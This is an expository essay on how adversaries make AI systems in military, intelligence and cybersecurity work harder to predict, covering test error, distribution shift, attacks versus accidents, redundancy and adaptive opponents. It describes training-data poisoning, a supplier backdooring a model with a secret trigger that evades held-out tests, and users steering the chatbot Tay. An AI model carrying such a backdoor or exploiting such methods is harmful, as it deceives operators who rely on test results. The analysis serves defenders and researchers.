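# How adversaries make AI systems in security domains harder to predict

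## AI in security work and what it means to predict it

Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and the companies that guard computer networks use artificial intelligence (AI), often to sort through more data than their staff could read. They work in security domains, meaning fields in which an operator has to expect opponents. An adversary is a person, group or state that gains if an AI system does something other than what its operator wants, such as an army that hides its tanks, a fraudster with a stolen card, or a hacker who hopes to stay inside a network unnoticed. An adversary can make a system fail and, less obviously, make the operator's forecast of when it will fail unreliable. Commanders and analysts rely on that forecast when they decide whether to trust an output.

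How much an adversary can degrade a forecast of an AI system's behavior depends on what the forecast consists of and how good it is without interference.

### Where the systems are at work

Target recognition software searches images from drones, aircraft and satellites for vehicles, missile launchers and other objects of military interest. Drone guidance software steers an aircraft towards a place or an object, sometimes after the radio link to the pilot is lost. Military decision-support software combines reports and proposes courses of action to a commander. Malware detectors examine files for harmful code, and intrusion detectors monitor a network for signs of a break-in. Spam and fraud filters score messages and payments and block those that score too high. Intelligence analysts use software to translate, search and summarise material, and in some cases to estimate what a foreign government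 will do next.

Some uses of AI in security work are now routine. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for analysing data and supporting targeting, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The department's AI chief said in the same month that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton, 2026). When one platform replaces several, an unforeseen error reaches more users at once. Wide use is not evidence of accuracy. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

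Decision support and intelligence analysis are harder to score than target recognition, because there is no set of correct answers to check a plan or a warning against. An American general quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* said that software was producing more plans, and faster, but that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check whether each one was viable. In intelligence, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, and a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute jointly examined whether current AI could help with strategic warning, meaning advance notice of major geopolitical events. SCSP (2025) says that an adversary often drives strategic surprise, so a system for strategic warning has to anticipate an opponent's choices.

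### Trained models and their test error

Most of these systems contain a trained model. In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rules, such as blocking any message whose sender is on a list. For a trained model, developers instead supply examples, called training data, such as a hundred thousand emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. A training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its answers closely match those marks. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers. Kostopoulos (2019) notes in *The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that the algorithm needs data for training and then fresh data to work on once it is in use.

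To measure how well a model performs, developers keep some labeled examples out of training and run the model on them. The test error is the share of these examples it gets wrong.

Suppose a malware detector misjudges 20 files out of 2,000. Its test error is 20/2,000, or 1%. Luck had some part in that figure, since another 2,000 files from the same source might have produced 15 errors, or 26. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual gauge of this luck is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that comes to √(0.01 × 0.99/2,000), about 0.22 percentage points. Going roughly two standard errors either side of 1% gives a 95% interval of 0.56% to 1.44%. The shortcut is slightly off when errors are rare, and methods better suited to small counts put the interval at roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. (The "95%" means that if developers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting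 intervals would contain the true rate.)

With that forecast, an office that checks 10,000 files a day can expect about 100 mistakes and plan for anything between 60 and 150. But the forecast assumes that future files come from the same source as the test files and that each is drawn independently. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which files were drawn. A bigger test with 200 errors in 20,000 files would narrow the interval to about 0.9% to 1.1%, but it wouldn't make the assumption any more likely to hold.

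If a tenth of the files in daily use are of a kind that was missing from the test, and the detector gets a quarter of those wrong, the overall error rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 25%, or 3.4%, which is more than double the top of the interval. The rate is higher because the files changed, not because the interval was miscalculated.

Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to train and test a system and the cases it handles in use. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a severe example from the US Air Force. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described an experimental target recognition program that did well in perfect conditions and then did badly after a subtle change. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* explains that developers had trained the program on sensor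 data from one vantage point and the test used data from another. The program was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence score was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said, in remarks that Air Force Times repeats, and he blamed the training data. These are round figures from a general's spoken account, so they show little beyond the size of the drop.

The confidence score matters most for prediction because it is the system's forecast of its own accuracy. The change of angle made both the score and the recognition unreliable. An operator relying on the score would have expected about 10 errors in 100 cases and got about 75. This kind of surprise is also hard to avoid in defence. A maker of self-driving cars can film roads from every angle in all weathers, but HotHardware points out that pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are hard to get.

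### What will the system do?

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Turing Institute, calls a system predictable to the extent that an observer has a good answer to the question "what will an AI system do?" An error rate measures only how often a system is wrong on average, whereas this question also covers correct outcomes. The test is whether anyone could have foreseen the outcome at the time of deployment, since an outcome can follow logically from the way a system works and still surprise everyone.

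Suppose an intrusion detector flags logins that depart from a user's habits. A brigade flies overnight to another continent, and the next morning the detector locks every officer out of email, which nobody on the staff predicted. An error count might still record no fault, because each flag is correct by the standard the developers set.

Taddeo and colleagues argue that operators can never close this gap completely, for two reasons. Design, development and deployment involve so many steps that no one can account for every source of error. Even without errors in design or development, a system may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that no one could have foreseen at deployment. The second problem is more troubling because better engineering does little to prevent it, whereas it can at least partly address errors.

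Other writers have tied predictability more closely to success. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told states discussing a possible ban on such weapons that the term was needed only because the older engineering standard of reliability no longer sufficed for machines that learn. Wallach's definition requires that, within the task limits of the design, "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result." This conflates predictability with success. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability, noting that a system can fail predictably. For example, a rifle that always shoots a hand's breadth to the left is unreliable in one sense, but a soldier who knows about it can predict the error and correct for it.

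*Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, quantifies the difference between accuracy and predictability using hypothetical software that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. A version that always picks the right department has an accuracy of 1, and one that always picks a wrong department has an accuracy of 0, but both are fully predictable because an observer can tell in advance whether each choice will be right. A version that picks at random is right a fifth of the time. The paper scores its predictability at 0.20 as well, which seems inconsistent with the paper's own definition, since a forecaster who always predicted "wrong" would be correct four times in five. Another measure in the paper, the average squared gap between forecast and result, fits the example better. It gives 0 for the version that is always wrong and, at best, 0.16 for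 the random one. Randomness does reduce predictability, but by less than the published score implies.

Their general definition is more useful than the example. They define the unpredictability of a system as the smallest error that any forecaster from a given class can achieve:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], with the minimum over all forecasters p̂ in a class F

Here i is the task, s is the system and u is the user. V is what the forecaster wants to know, such as whether the result will be acceptable, and v is the actual outcome. S is a penalty for the gap between the two, and E averages that penalty over the tasks, systems and users that come up. The mix of cases that E averages over and F, the class of forecasters, both lie outside the machine, so changing either one changes Q even when the software stays the same.

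Zhou and colleagues illustrate the point with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which performs validly 62.5% of the time on average. For two of the cars, a single feature of the journey (how winding the road is, or how thick the fog is) is enough to predict whether a trip will go well. For two more, the prediction requires both features. The failures of the last two follow no simple pattern in either feature. An owner of one of the first two cars can avoid bad trips by checking the road or the fog, but an owner of one of the last two can't, even though the average is the same.

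### An observer, a time and a setting

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reached a similar view. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asked what predictability means for military AI and how much of it a given use requires. A later summary of the institute's work, *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), reports that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it depends on the environment and the observer's capacity to understand the system, among other things. This finding and the question from Taddeo and colleagues together give a working definition of predictability: how well a given person, at a given time, can say what a system will do in a given setting.

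Suppose one ticket in a million wins a lottery. Before the draw, nobody can name the winning ticket, however well they understand the machine, but anyone can say that a particular ticket will lose and be right 999,999 times in a million. How predictable the lottery is therefore depends on the question. It also depends on when the question is asked and who answers it, because after the draw the official who has read the number knows the winner and the ticket holders at home do not. Zhou and colleagues use the standard terms for this difference. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no further knowledge removes, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limits of information or modelling and can in principle be reduced. Uncertainty about the winner is aleatoric before the draw and epistemic for the ticket holders afterwards, since a phone call could tell them the result.

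A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input, but it can still be hard to predict. Suppose a scout vehicle runs such a program, which was trained in the desert, and the vehicle enters a foggy port. The crew can't predict what the program will do there, because they don't know which images the camera will capture and have never seen the program's output on similar ones. An engineer with a copy of the program and a day of recordings from the port could remove much of this uncertainty by running the program on the recordings. The program is then fairly predictable for the engineer but quite unpredictable for the crew, and the engineer may not work for the vehicle's operator.

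Even a sound forecast of a system's behaviour can go out of date within months, because the system itself may change. Wallach points out that every corrected error and every added feature can alter behaviour in ways that only further testing would reveal, and that no military can afford to retest constantly.

Unlike the crew in the port, the lottery player knows the odds and so knows exactly how uncertain the outcome is.

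### Known unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), the second UNIDIR report, examines the crew's position. An autonomous system, one that carries out its task without step-by-step human control, needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used. Conflict makes all four conditions harder to meet. The report concludes that such systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing, and that they will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". The title refers to these failures because an operator can be certain that they will occur but unable to specify them.

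Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives examples of errors in military AI. A camera trained in desert glare may misread a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. In a 2020 presentation by a military sensor company, a targeting algorithm meant to distinguish military from civilian vehicles marked a pedestrian in a car park and a tree as identical targets. The article also explains why it matters whether testing has exposed an error. Soldiers know to watch for a camera confusing trees with civilians if testing has revealed the problem. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, they have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

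Developers can anticipate some odd situations, such as fog, glare and radiators, so "impossible to anticipate" is too strong if taken literally. But they can't list every one or know which will turn up on a given day. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay on self-driving cars, argues that rare events are each too unlikely to appear in the training data but together too numerous to ignore. In one of its examples, a system that had seen no yellow raincoats in training classified anything yellow as a road sign. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation, and each comes up once in 100,000 cases. Together they make up 1% of everything the system meets. A test of 2,000 cases will contain about 20 of them, so the testers will not have seen about 980 of the kinds.

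Holland Michel goes further in UNIDIR's press release for the report (2021), saying that all complex weapons fail but autonomous systems are unique in that their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". They may not be unique, since Wallach uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accidents" for disasters in complex systems in which no one does anything wrong, and the term applies to far more than autonomous weapons. A safer claim is that trained models have more such failures than other complex systems, and that it is harder to tell from their design what will trigger them.

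If a review has given an army no specific reason to expect a particular failure, it is hard to blame anyone for not guarding against it. But everybody knows that all autonomous systems fail somehow, which might itself be a reason to expect harm. Spazian and colleagues call this a paradox and leave it unresolved. Writers also disagree about how to respond to the risk. Wallach weighs the probability of a bad event by its consequences and concludes that states should prohibit autonomous weapons broadly, above all those able to launch nuclear warheads. Taddeo and colleagues would reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practical and tolerate less of it as the stakes rise, though they concede that this framework alone would not be enough. Both positions assume that someone can at least roughly estimate the unpredictability, but no such estimate exists for known unknowns.

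### Sources of unpredictability with no adversary present

All of this can happen without anyone intending it. UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) lists the technology's inherent safety risks separately from its cybersecurity risks, and opacity, unfamiliar conditions and random outputs are among the safety risks.

Opacity means people cannot follow how a model gets from input to output. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that engineers typically have no formal theory to guarantee a model's behaviour. Modern War Institute's *Laplace’s Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the researcher Sam Bowman on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Bowman wrote in early 2023 that no technique could satisfactorily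 lay out what knowledge or goals lie behind a model's output.

Zhou and colleagues stress that a forecaster can still predict an opaque model from a record of its past successes and failures, without knowing the mechanism, much as a dog's owner can predict the dog without knowing neurology. This works as long as new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, the forecaster would need to understand the mechanism, which isn't possible with an opaque model.

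The harm an opaque system can do depends on what it is allowed to do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares two uses of the same object identification software, which is equally opaque in both. In one, the software labels an object as a threat and a human decides what to do next. In the other, it is part of a weapon that engages whatever the software labels a threat, which may lead to mistaken engagements that nobody could have foreseen.

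An operator experiences distribution shift as unfamiliar conditions. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, observes that people often cope with the unfamiliar through common sense, while a model has only the correlations in its training data. The chapter also warns that engineers can treat the breaking of a steel axle as a random process and reason about its probability, but a model's mistakes are usually not random. A recognition program that misreads one white van in snow will probably misread the next one. An error rate of 1% may therefore mean mistakes spread evenly across cases, or no mistakes for a month followed by a day when almost everything goes wrong.

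Randomness in outputs mainly concerns language models. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and in common settings the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which examines language models in military decision-making, attributes their unpredictable behaviour to a random training process. But the model's parameters are fixed once training ends, and answers to the same question vary because the software picks fragments at random. The paper also argues that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem, which is plainly true for this kind of randomness. If a staff officer puts the same question to the model a thousand times and 30 of the answers recommend a strike, the officer can estimate the chance of that recommendation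 at about 3%. The officer still cannot know what the next answer will be, but the estimate holds as long as the model, the wording of the question and the reports supplied with it do not change.

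## How an attack differs from an accident

The staff officer's estimate of 3% holds only while the reports given to the model stay the same, and an enemy may be writing some of them. Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham contrasted Murphy's computer with Satan's computer. Murphy's computer, named after the rule that whatever can go wrong will, suffers from random faults. A hostile opponent controls Satan's computer and makes its answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

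A cryptographic protocol is a fixed exchange of about two to five messages by which computers establish who is at the other end. Even a program this short can be hard to get right. A flaw in a protocol that Roger Needham helped design went unnoticed for 17 years, and a flaw in another well-known protocol went unnoticed for 12.

One of their cases is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working at night while its central computers were busy, so it wrote an encrypted copy of each customer's PIN on the card for the machine to check. Nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine changed the account number on a card to someone else's and withdrew that person's money with the card's original PIN. Wear and tear could do the same only if it turned one valid account number into another and left the encrypted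 PIN intact. The bank could have run its machines for decades without such an accident, but the criminal did it at will and taught others. The fraud led to at least two trials and forced the bank to stop working offline.

An attacker has to be persistent but need not be brilliant. Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, stresses that the adversary wants the worst failure at the worst time, "again and again". Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which most security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management.

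*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between an accident and an attack with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares the two. With a 32-bit checksum, a message thoroughly scrambled by noise will pass about once in four billion times. But someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match, so the altered message passes every time and the one-in-four-billion estimate doesn't apply. The remedy is a code that depends on a secret key.

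### Two taxonomies of failure

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) applies the contrast to trained models, listing 11 kinds of intentional failure and six kinds of unintentional failure. An intentional failure comes from an active adversary who wants to change the system's answers, learn private training data or copy the model. In an unintentional failure, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That description fits the paper's example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward covers only moving a box, but not its example of image recognition that gets worse in fog, because there the answers are wrong.

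Attacks and accidents are easier to tell apart by cause than by outcome. A failure is induced if an adversary brought it about by choosing or altering what the system learns from, receives or faces, and accidental if nobody selected its cause for its effect on the system. If the wind blows down a stop sign and a self-driving car runs through the junction, the failure is accidental. If someone takes the sign down to make the car crash, the failure is induced, even though the car's software does the same thing. Siva Kumar and colleagues repeat a warning that defenders who prepare for tampering overlook the wind, which is the more realistic worry.

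They also judged that seven of the 11 attacks break no traditional rule about access to a computer. In these seven, the attacker submits a picture or a query as any legitimate user might, so a record of who logged in, and with what permission, can look the same after an attack as after an accident.

UNIDIR separates safety risks from security risks in the same way. Besides trouble with unfamiliar conditions, the safety risks include faulty specification, in which the system pursues the goal its designers wrote rather than the one they meant. The security risks are attacks that extract information about the model, corrupt what it learns or receives, or slow or stop the system. Extracting information does not itself change what the system does, but UNIDIR notes that attackers often want the information to manipulate the model later.

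UNIDIR treats the people who use a system as a separate category of causes of failure. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, the displays were confusing and the crews lacked training. UNIDIR attributes the deaths to a mix of such causes, none of them the work of an enemy, so the shootdowns were accidents even though they happened during a war.

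*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between attacks and accidents for American national security agencies, whose AI systems it describes as likely targets of sustained adversarial effort. These agencies must expect both kinds of failure, and their records of accidents are poor evidence about attacks.

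### What an opponent changes

An accidental fault occurs only when its triggering conditions happen to arise, but an attacker who knows those conditions can create them. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, observe that a failure might happen by accident once in a million times, while an attacker who controls the path to it might exploit it 100% of the time. At that accident rate, a fraud filter that scores a million payments a year would miss about one by chance, whereas a fraudster who could trigger the fault at will could get every payment they sent past the filter.

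The arithmetic of risk changes too. An engineer who worries about accidents adds up the losses in all possible cases and weights each by its probability:

expected loss = Σ p(x) · L(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of case x and L(x) is the loss it causes. An engineer who worries about attacks looks for the largest loss that the opponent can bring about:

worst loss = max L(x), over every case x within the opponent's reach

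A very rare case usually adds little to the sum because p(x) is tiny. The second formula contains no p(x), so rarity gives no protection. This formula is also pessimistic because it assumes the opponent finds the most damaging case. A real opponent may find a milder one or none.

Qi and colleagues note that security researchers often dismiss a defence as soon as one attack defeats it. They warn against judging protection against accidents by the same standard. In image recognition, a defence that attackers had beaten still made models considerably more robust to ordinary image corruption, such as noise.

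An attacker also chooses when the system fails. Suppose an air-defence system cannot track aircraft for one hour in every thousand. If these outages are random, a raid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting during one. An enemy who can cause an outage of the same length will cause it as the raiding aircraft cross the border. The system is available 99.9% of the time in both cases, so a commander who looked only at that figure would see no difference.

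An attack that works once will probably work again, including for other people. Fred Schneider (2007) points out that designing an attack may take expertise or secret information, but its designer can then package and distribute it so that almost anyone can launch it. When an accident happens at one site, other sites learn what to avoid, and nobody gains by reproducing the accident.

Unlike an accident, an attack may be deliberately hidden from the operator before it happens, which makes it hard to diagnose afterwards. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a malicious supplier who trains a model to respond wrongly to a secret trigger and correctly to nearly everything else, including the examples the buyer has held back for testing. The buyer measures a low test error, which is accurate only for inputs without the trigger.

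Repairs are also less useful against attacks than against accidents. Accidental risks are fairly stable once someone has identified them, according to Qi and colleagues, so engineers who fix a camera's problems with fog can expect its other causes of failure to stay much the same. Against an adversary, UNIDIR says, a defence often brings only a limited and short-lived advantage before the adversary moves on to another vulnerability. Lin and colleagues add that the repair may itself create a new one. The operator can predict that the old attack will stop working, but has much less basis for predicting how many attacks will succeed next year.

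### Why backups help less

Engineers commonly guard against accidents with backups. If two checks each miss 1 case in 100 and their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, then both miss only 1 case in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Independence is hard to get even when nobody is attacking. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that it has proved untenable to assume that different versions of a program fail independently. One reason is that some cases are hard for every version. Suppose that each check misses 0.5% of ordinary cases and 50.5% of a hard kind that makes up 1% of the total. Each check still misses 1% overall. But even if the misses are independent within each kind, both checks together now miss about 26 cases in 10,000:

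P(both miss) = p² + Var(m) = 0.0001 + 0.002475 ≈ 0.0026

In this formula, p is the average miss rate and Var(m) is the variance of the miss rate m from case to case. The more the cases differ in difficulty, the less the backup adds.

An opponent goes straight to the hard kind of case, where both checks miss about one in four (0.505 × 0.505). After a few tries the opponent will probably have a case that beats both, and can use it from then on. Even if the checks were perfectly independent, about 100 of a million possible cases would get past both, and the opponent needs only one of them. The figure of 1 in 10,000 then describes, at most, how hard the search is, and an opponent who understands the checks can shorten it.

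Exact copies are worse, because an input that fools one copy of a deterministic program fools all of them. Schneider makes this point about replication, which means running the same service on several computers. Computers in separate places tend to break down independently, but an attack that compromises one would probably compromise the others if repeated. Schneider concludes that simple replication helps a system tolerate faults but not attacks. UNIDIR applies the same reasoning to drones that share code, since whoever seizes control of one may in effect have seized control of all of them. A planner who knows that a fleet loses two drones a month to accidents can't tell from that figure that an attack could take the whole fleet in an afternoon.

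Backups keep some value if they differ in the right way. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend that each layer of defence be especially strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. In principle, such layers can do better than independent ones. If every case that beats one check fails against the other, the probability that both miss is zero, and an attacker searching for a case that beats both will find none. Littlewood and Strigini concede that designers may never achieve this, since every layer lets something through. An operator who fears accidents can tolerate a small set of cases that beat both checks, but one who fears an opponent has to ask whether the opponent could exploit any of them.

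### Chance and strategic risk

The difference also affects where to put defences. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) distinguished uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to an "adverse interested party", and worked out how best to divide a limited budget among sites in each case. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

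An invented example shows why. A strike would cause a loss of 100 at site A or 60 at site B if the site were undefended. The defender has ten units of defence, and each unit reduces the loss at the site it protects by 10. One of the two sites will be hit.

Suppose first that the danger is a flood, which strikes A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. A unit spent at A cuts the expected loss by 1 (0.1 × 10), and a unit spent at B cuts it by 9. The defender should therefore protect B completely, which takes six units, and spend the other four at A. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0, or 6.

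Unlike a flood, an opponent who can see the defences will strike the site with more left to lose. Here that is A, and the loss is 60. The defender does better with seven units at A and three at B, so that either site would lose 30 if attacked. If the defender then moved a unit from one site to the other, the opponent would strike the site that gave it up, and the loss would be more than 30.

| Units at A and B | Left to lose at A | Left to lose at B | Expected loss from the flood | Loss to the opponent |
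|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 60 | 0 | 6 | 60 |
| 7 and 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 24 | 37.5 |

The last row divides the budget in proportion to what each site could lose. This division is not the best against either danger. Golany and colleagues likewise found that the common practice of proportional allocation matches neither of their solutions. Preparing for either danger raises the expected loss if the other one occurs. A defender who prepares for an opponent and gets a flood expects to lose 30 instead of 6.

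With the defences split four and six, the defender forecasts a loss of 6 and the opponent inflicts one of 60. The record of past floods was accurate, and B was the site that disasters usually hit. But the opponent, unlike a flood, chooses a target based on where the defender has put the units. Zhuang and Bier (2007) find a similar gap in the "all-hazards" approach to emergencies, which looks for measures that work against every kind of disaster and does not explicitly consider how a terrorist would analyse those measures and respond. The illustration assumes a well-informed opponent who cares only about damage. One who can't see the defences, or who wants to hit B for symbolic reasons, would not reliably attack where the damage is greatest.

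### The main argument

The same reasoning applies to a system's test results. It has three premises.

1. A forecast drawn from test results assumes that later cases come from the same source as the test cases.
2. In a security domain, an opponent supplies some of the later cases.
3. The opponent selects those cases for their effect on the system.

It follows that the test error does not forecast how the system will perform under attack.

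This is compatible with the system doing well under attack. The test simply hasn't measured it. If an opponent supplies a share q of all cases, the overall error rate is

(1 − q) · e + q · a

where e is the error rate on ordinary cases and a is the error rate on the opponent's. An ordinary test estimates e. It gives no information about q, and very little about a.

The office plans for 60 to 150 mistakes a day from its malware detector. If an intruder sends ten files a day and the detector passes all ten, the expected number of mistakes rises from about 100 to about 110, which is still within the range. The forecast of the daily total remains correct even though the detector has failed on every file the intruder sent. Attacks can leave an average almost unchanged because they are few, even when they do most of the harm.

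Each premise can fail. The second is false where no opponent can reach the input, as with software that sorts an army's own orders for spare parts over a secure network. The first can fail when testing a malware detector, because the test files include real malware and so opponents supplied some of the test cases. Including malware makes the test more informative, but attackers wrote those files to get past earlier detectors, and the next attacker may be trying to get past this one.

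The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a matter of degree. A spammer who sends the same message to ten million addresses has selected it for its effect on filters in general, if at all, so a test on last month's spam may forecast the result quite well. The same test is a worse forecast against a foreign intelligence service that obtains a copy of the filter and tries messages until one gets through. Test error becomes a less reliable forecast as an opponent knows more about a particular system and has more to gain.

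The argument doesn't affect the ordinary use of test error. Qi and colleagues make a similar point about language models, that safety training reduces accidental harm even though determined attackers get around it. Littlewood and Strigini believe the probability of attack could be estimated in another way, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

### Hard cases

Some failures are caused by hostile acts aimed at something else. Suppose an army jams satellite navigation along a front to throw incoming missiles off course, and a surveillance drone that relies on the same signals flies into a hill. The jamming wasn't meant to affect the drone, so the failure is accidental. That makes it somewhat easier to predict, because the jamming isn't aimed at weak points in the drone's software, and trial flights without the signal would give a fair idea of what to expect. But unlike bad weather, jamming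 is heaviest when missiles are in the air, which is probably when the commander most wants the drone. If the jamming crew notice the crash and keep transmitting to cause another, the next crash is an induced failure.

When separately developed AI systems interact, they may behave in unexpected ways. Horvitz and colleagues class this as an unintentional failure, even if one of the systems belongs to an adversary. This fits the same rule, as long as neither side chose its system's behaviour to affect the other.

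Users' motives can make a failure hard to classify, but they hardly matter for prediction. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and some users taught it to say offensive things. Siva Kumar and colleagues list this among intentional failures. Qi and colleagues put it in a grey area, since casual users may feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for amusement. If users chose messages for their effect on Tay, a test on ordinary conversation could not have forecast the result, whether they meant to sabotage it or were just bored.

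Wrong labels in training data may come from a tired clerk or a saboteur. If the clerk's errors fall at random, they do little lasting damage, because with enough data the correct labels outweigh them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) cites the well-known result that many learning methods can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy despite random label errors, provided the error rate stays clearly below one half.

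A training set might contain 10,000 labelled pictures, 500 for each of 20 kinds of vehicle, with 500 of the labels wrong. If the errors are random, they affect about 25 pictures of each kind, and the model can still learn from the other 475. A saboteur can instead label all 500 rocket launchers as lorries. The model then learns to call launchers lorries, and if launchers are as common in use as in the data, it gets 5% of all cases wrong. If the developers set aside some of these pictures for testing, the launchers among them are also labelled as lorries, so the test counts the model's mistakes as correct answers.

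*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, models the attacker as an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows everything the learning program has done so far. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that once this adversary corrupts a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, no method can guarantee an error rate of ε, however much data it has. For a target error of 1%, that share is about 0.99%. With random label errors, a learner could in principle reach the same target even if 40% of the labels were wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the adversary may corrupt a whole example and not only its label. Small amounts of corruption can do great damage in practice too. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on software that sets doses of a blood thinner, in which malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about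 75% for half of the patients.

Real labelling mistakes are seldom completely random. A clerk who has never seen a rocket launcher may label all 500 launchers as lorries in good faith, and the resulting model will be as bad as the saboteur's, with a test error that looks just as good. The two cases differ once the model is in use, because the saboteur's army can deliberately send launchers past the cameras that run it, whereas after the clerk's mistake launchers appear only as often as they happen to turn up.

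Finally, an opponent may exploit a fault that was first revealed by accident. Suppose a border camera overlooks people under large umbrellas, and the guards discover this after three misses in a rainy year. Smugglers hear of it and buy umbrellas. The same fault caused both the accidental misses in the rain and the later induced ones, so "accidental" and "induced" have to describe each failure rather than the fault behind it. Lin and colleagues and UNIDIR both warn that unintended flaws can become openings for attack in this way.

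The forecast that the camera would miss three times a year was sound until the smugglers learned that umbrellas caused the misses. It then became worthless, though nobody had touched the camera. Littlewood and Strigini separate the first use of a security hole from later uses because intruders who know of a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it.

This also makes lessons harder to share. Qi and colleagues write that when the United States considered helping other countries reduce the risks of nuclear weapons, it often found accident-prevention techniques easier to share than techniques for security against malicious actors, because sharing the security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. A notice about the border camera would belong to both categories, because its warning to other guards about umbrellas would be just as useful to a smuggler.

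## Opponents who change what they do in response to a system

An adversary adapts by changing their behavior in response to a system, without tampering with it. The smugglers who bought umbrellas adapted to the border camera. Adaptation differs from most other kinds of distribution shift because the system's own weakness causes the change, as the camera's did here.

### Drift and adaptation

Concept drift is distribution shift that builds up over time. Phone makers release new operating systems and programmers take up new tools, so a detector trained on last year's apps has to classify apps that look different. Unlike this ordinary drift, which would have happened without the detector, opponents' adaptation is a response to it.

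A little notation makes the difference exact. Let f be the system and P the source of its cases. The expected error is then

R(f, P)

which is what an ordinary test estimates. Under drift the source changes with time, so the error at time t is R(f, Pₜ). With an adapting opponent the source depends on the system, and the error is

R(f, P(f))

where P(f) is the mix of cases that arrives once f is in use and opponents have responded to it.

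Suppose a buyer tests two filters, f and g, on the same messages, and f makes fewer errors. The buyer needs to know how each filter performs on the messages it would face once deployed, which means comparing R(f, P(f)) with R(g, P(g)). Neither P(f) nor P(g) exists until somebody deploys that filter. The filter with the worse test score could still be the better purchase if its weak points are harder to exploit. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods built to cope with drift do not solve this problem, because they let the source of the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

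As an illustration, imagine a filter that catches 95% of hostile messages. The senders discover a form of message that it catches only 20% of the time, and they move 60% of their traffic to that form. The catch rate becomes

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 38% + 12% = 50%

The filter has not changed and would still score 95% on the original test messages, but 500 of every 1,000 hostile messages now get through instead of 50. An operator who knew both catch rates, but not how many senders would switch, could predict only that the overall rate would be between 20% and 95%.

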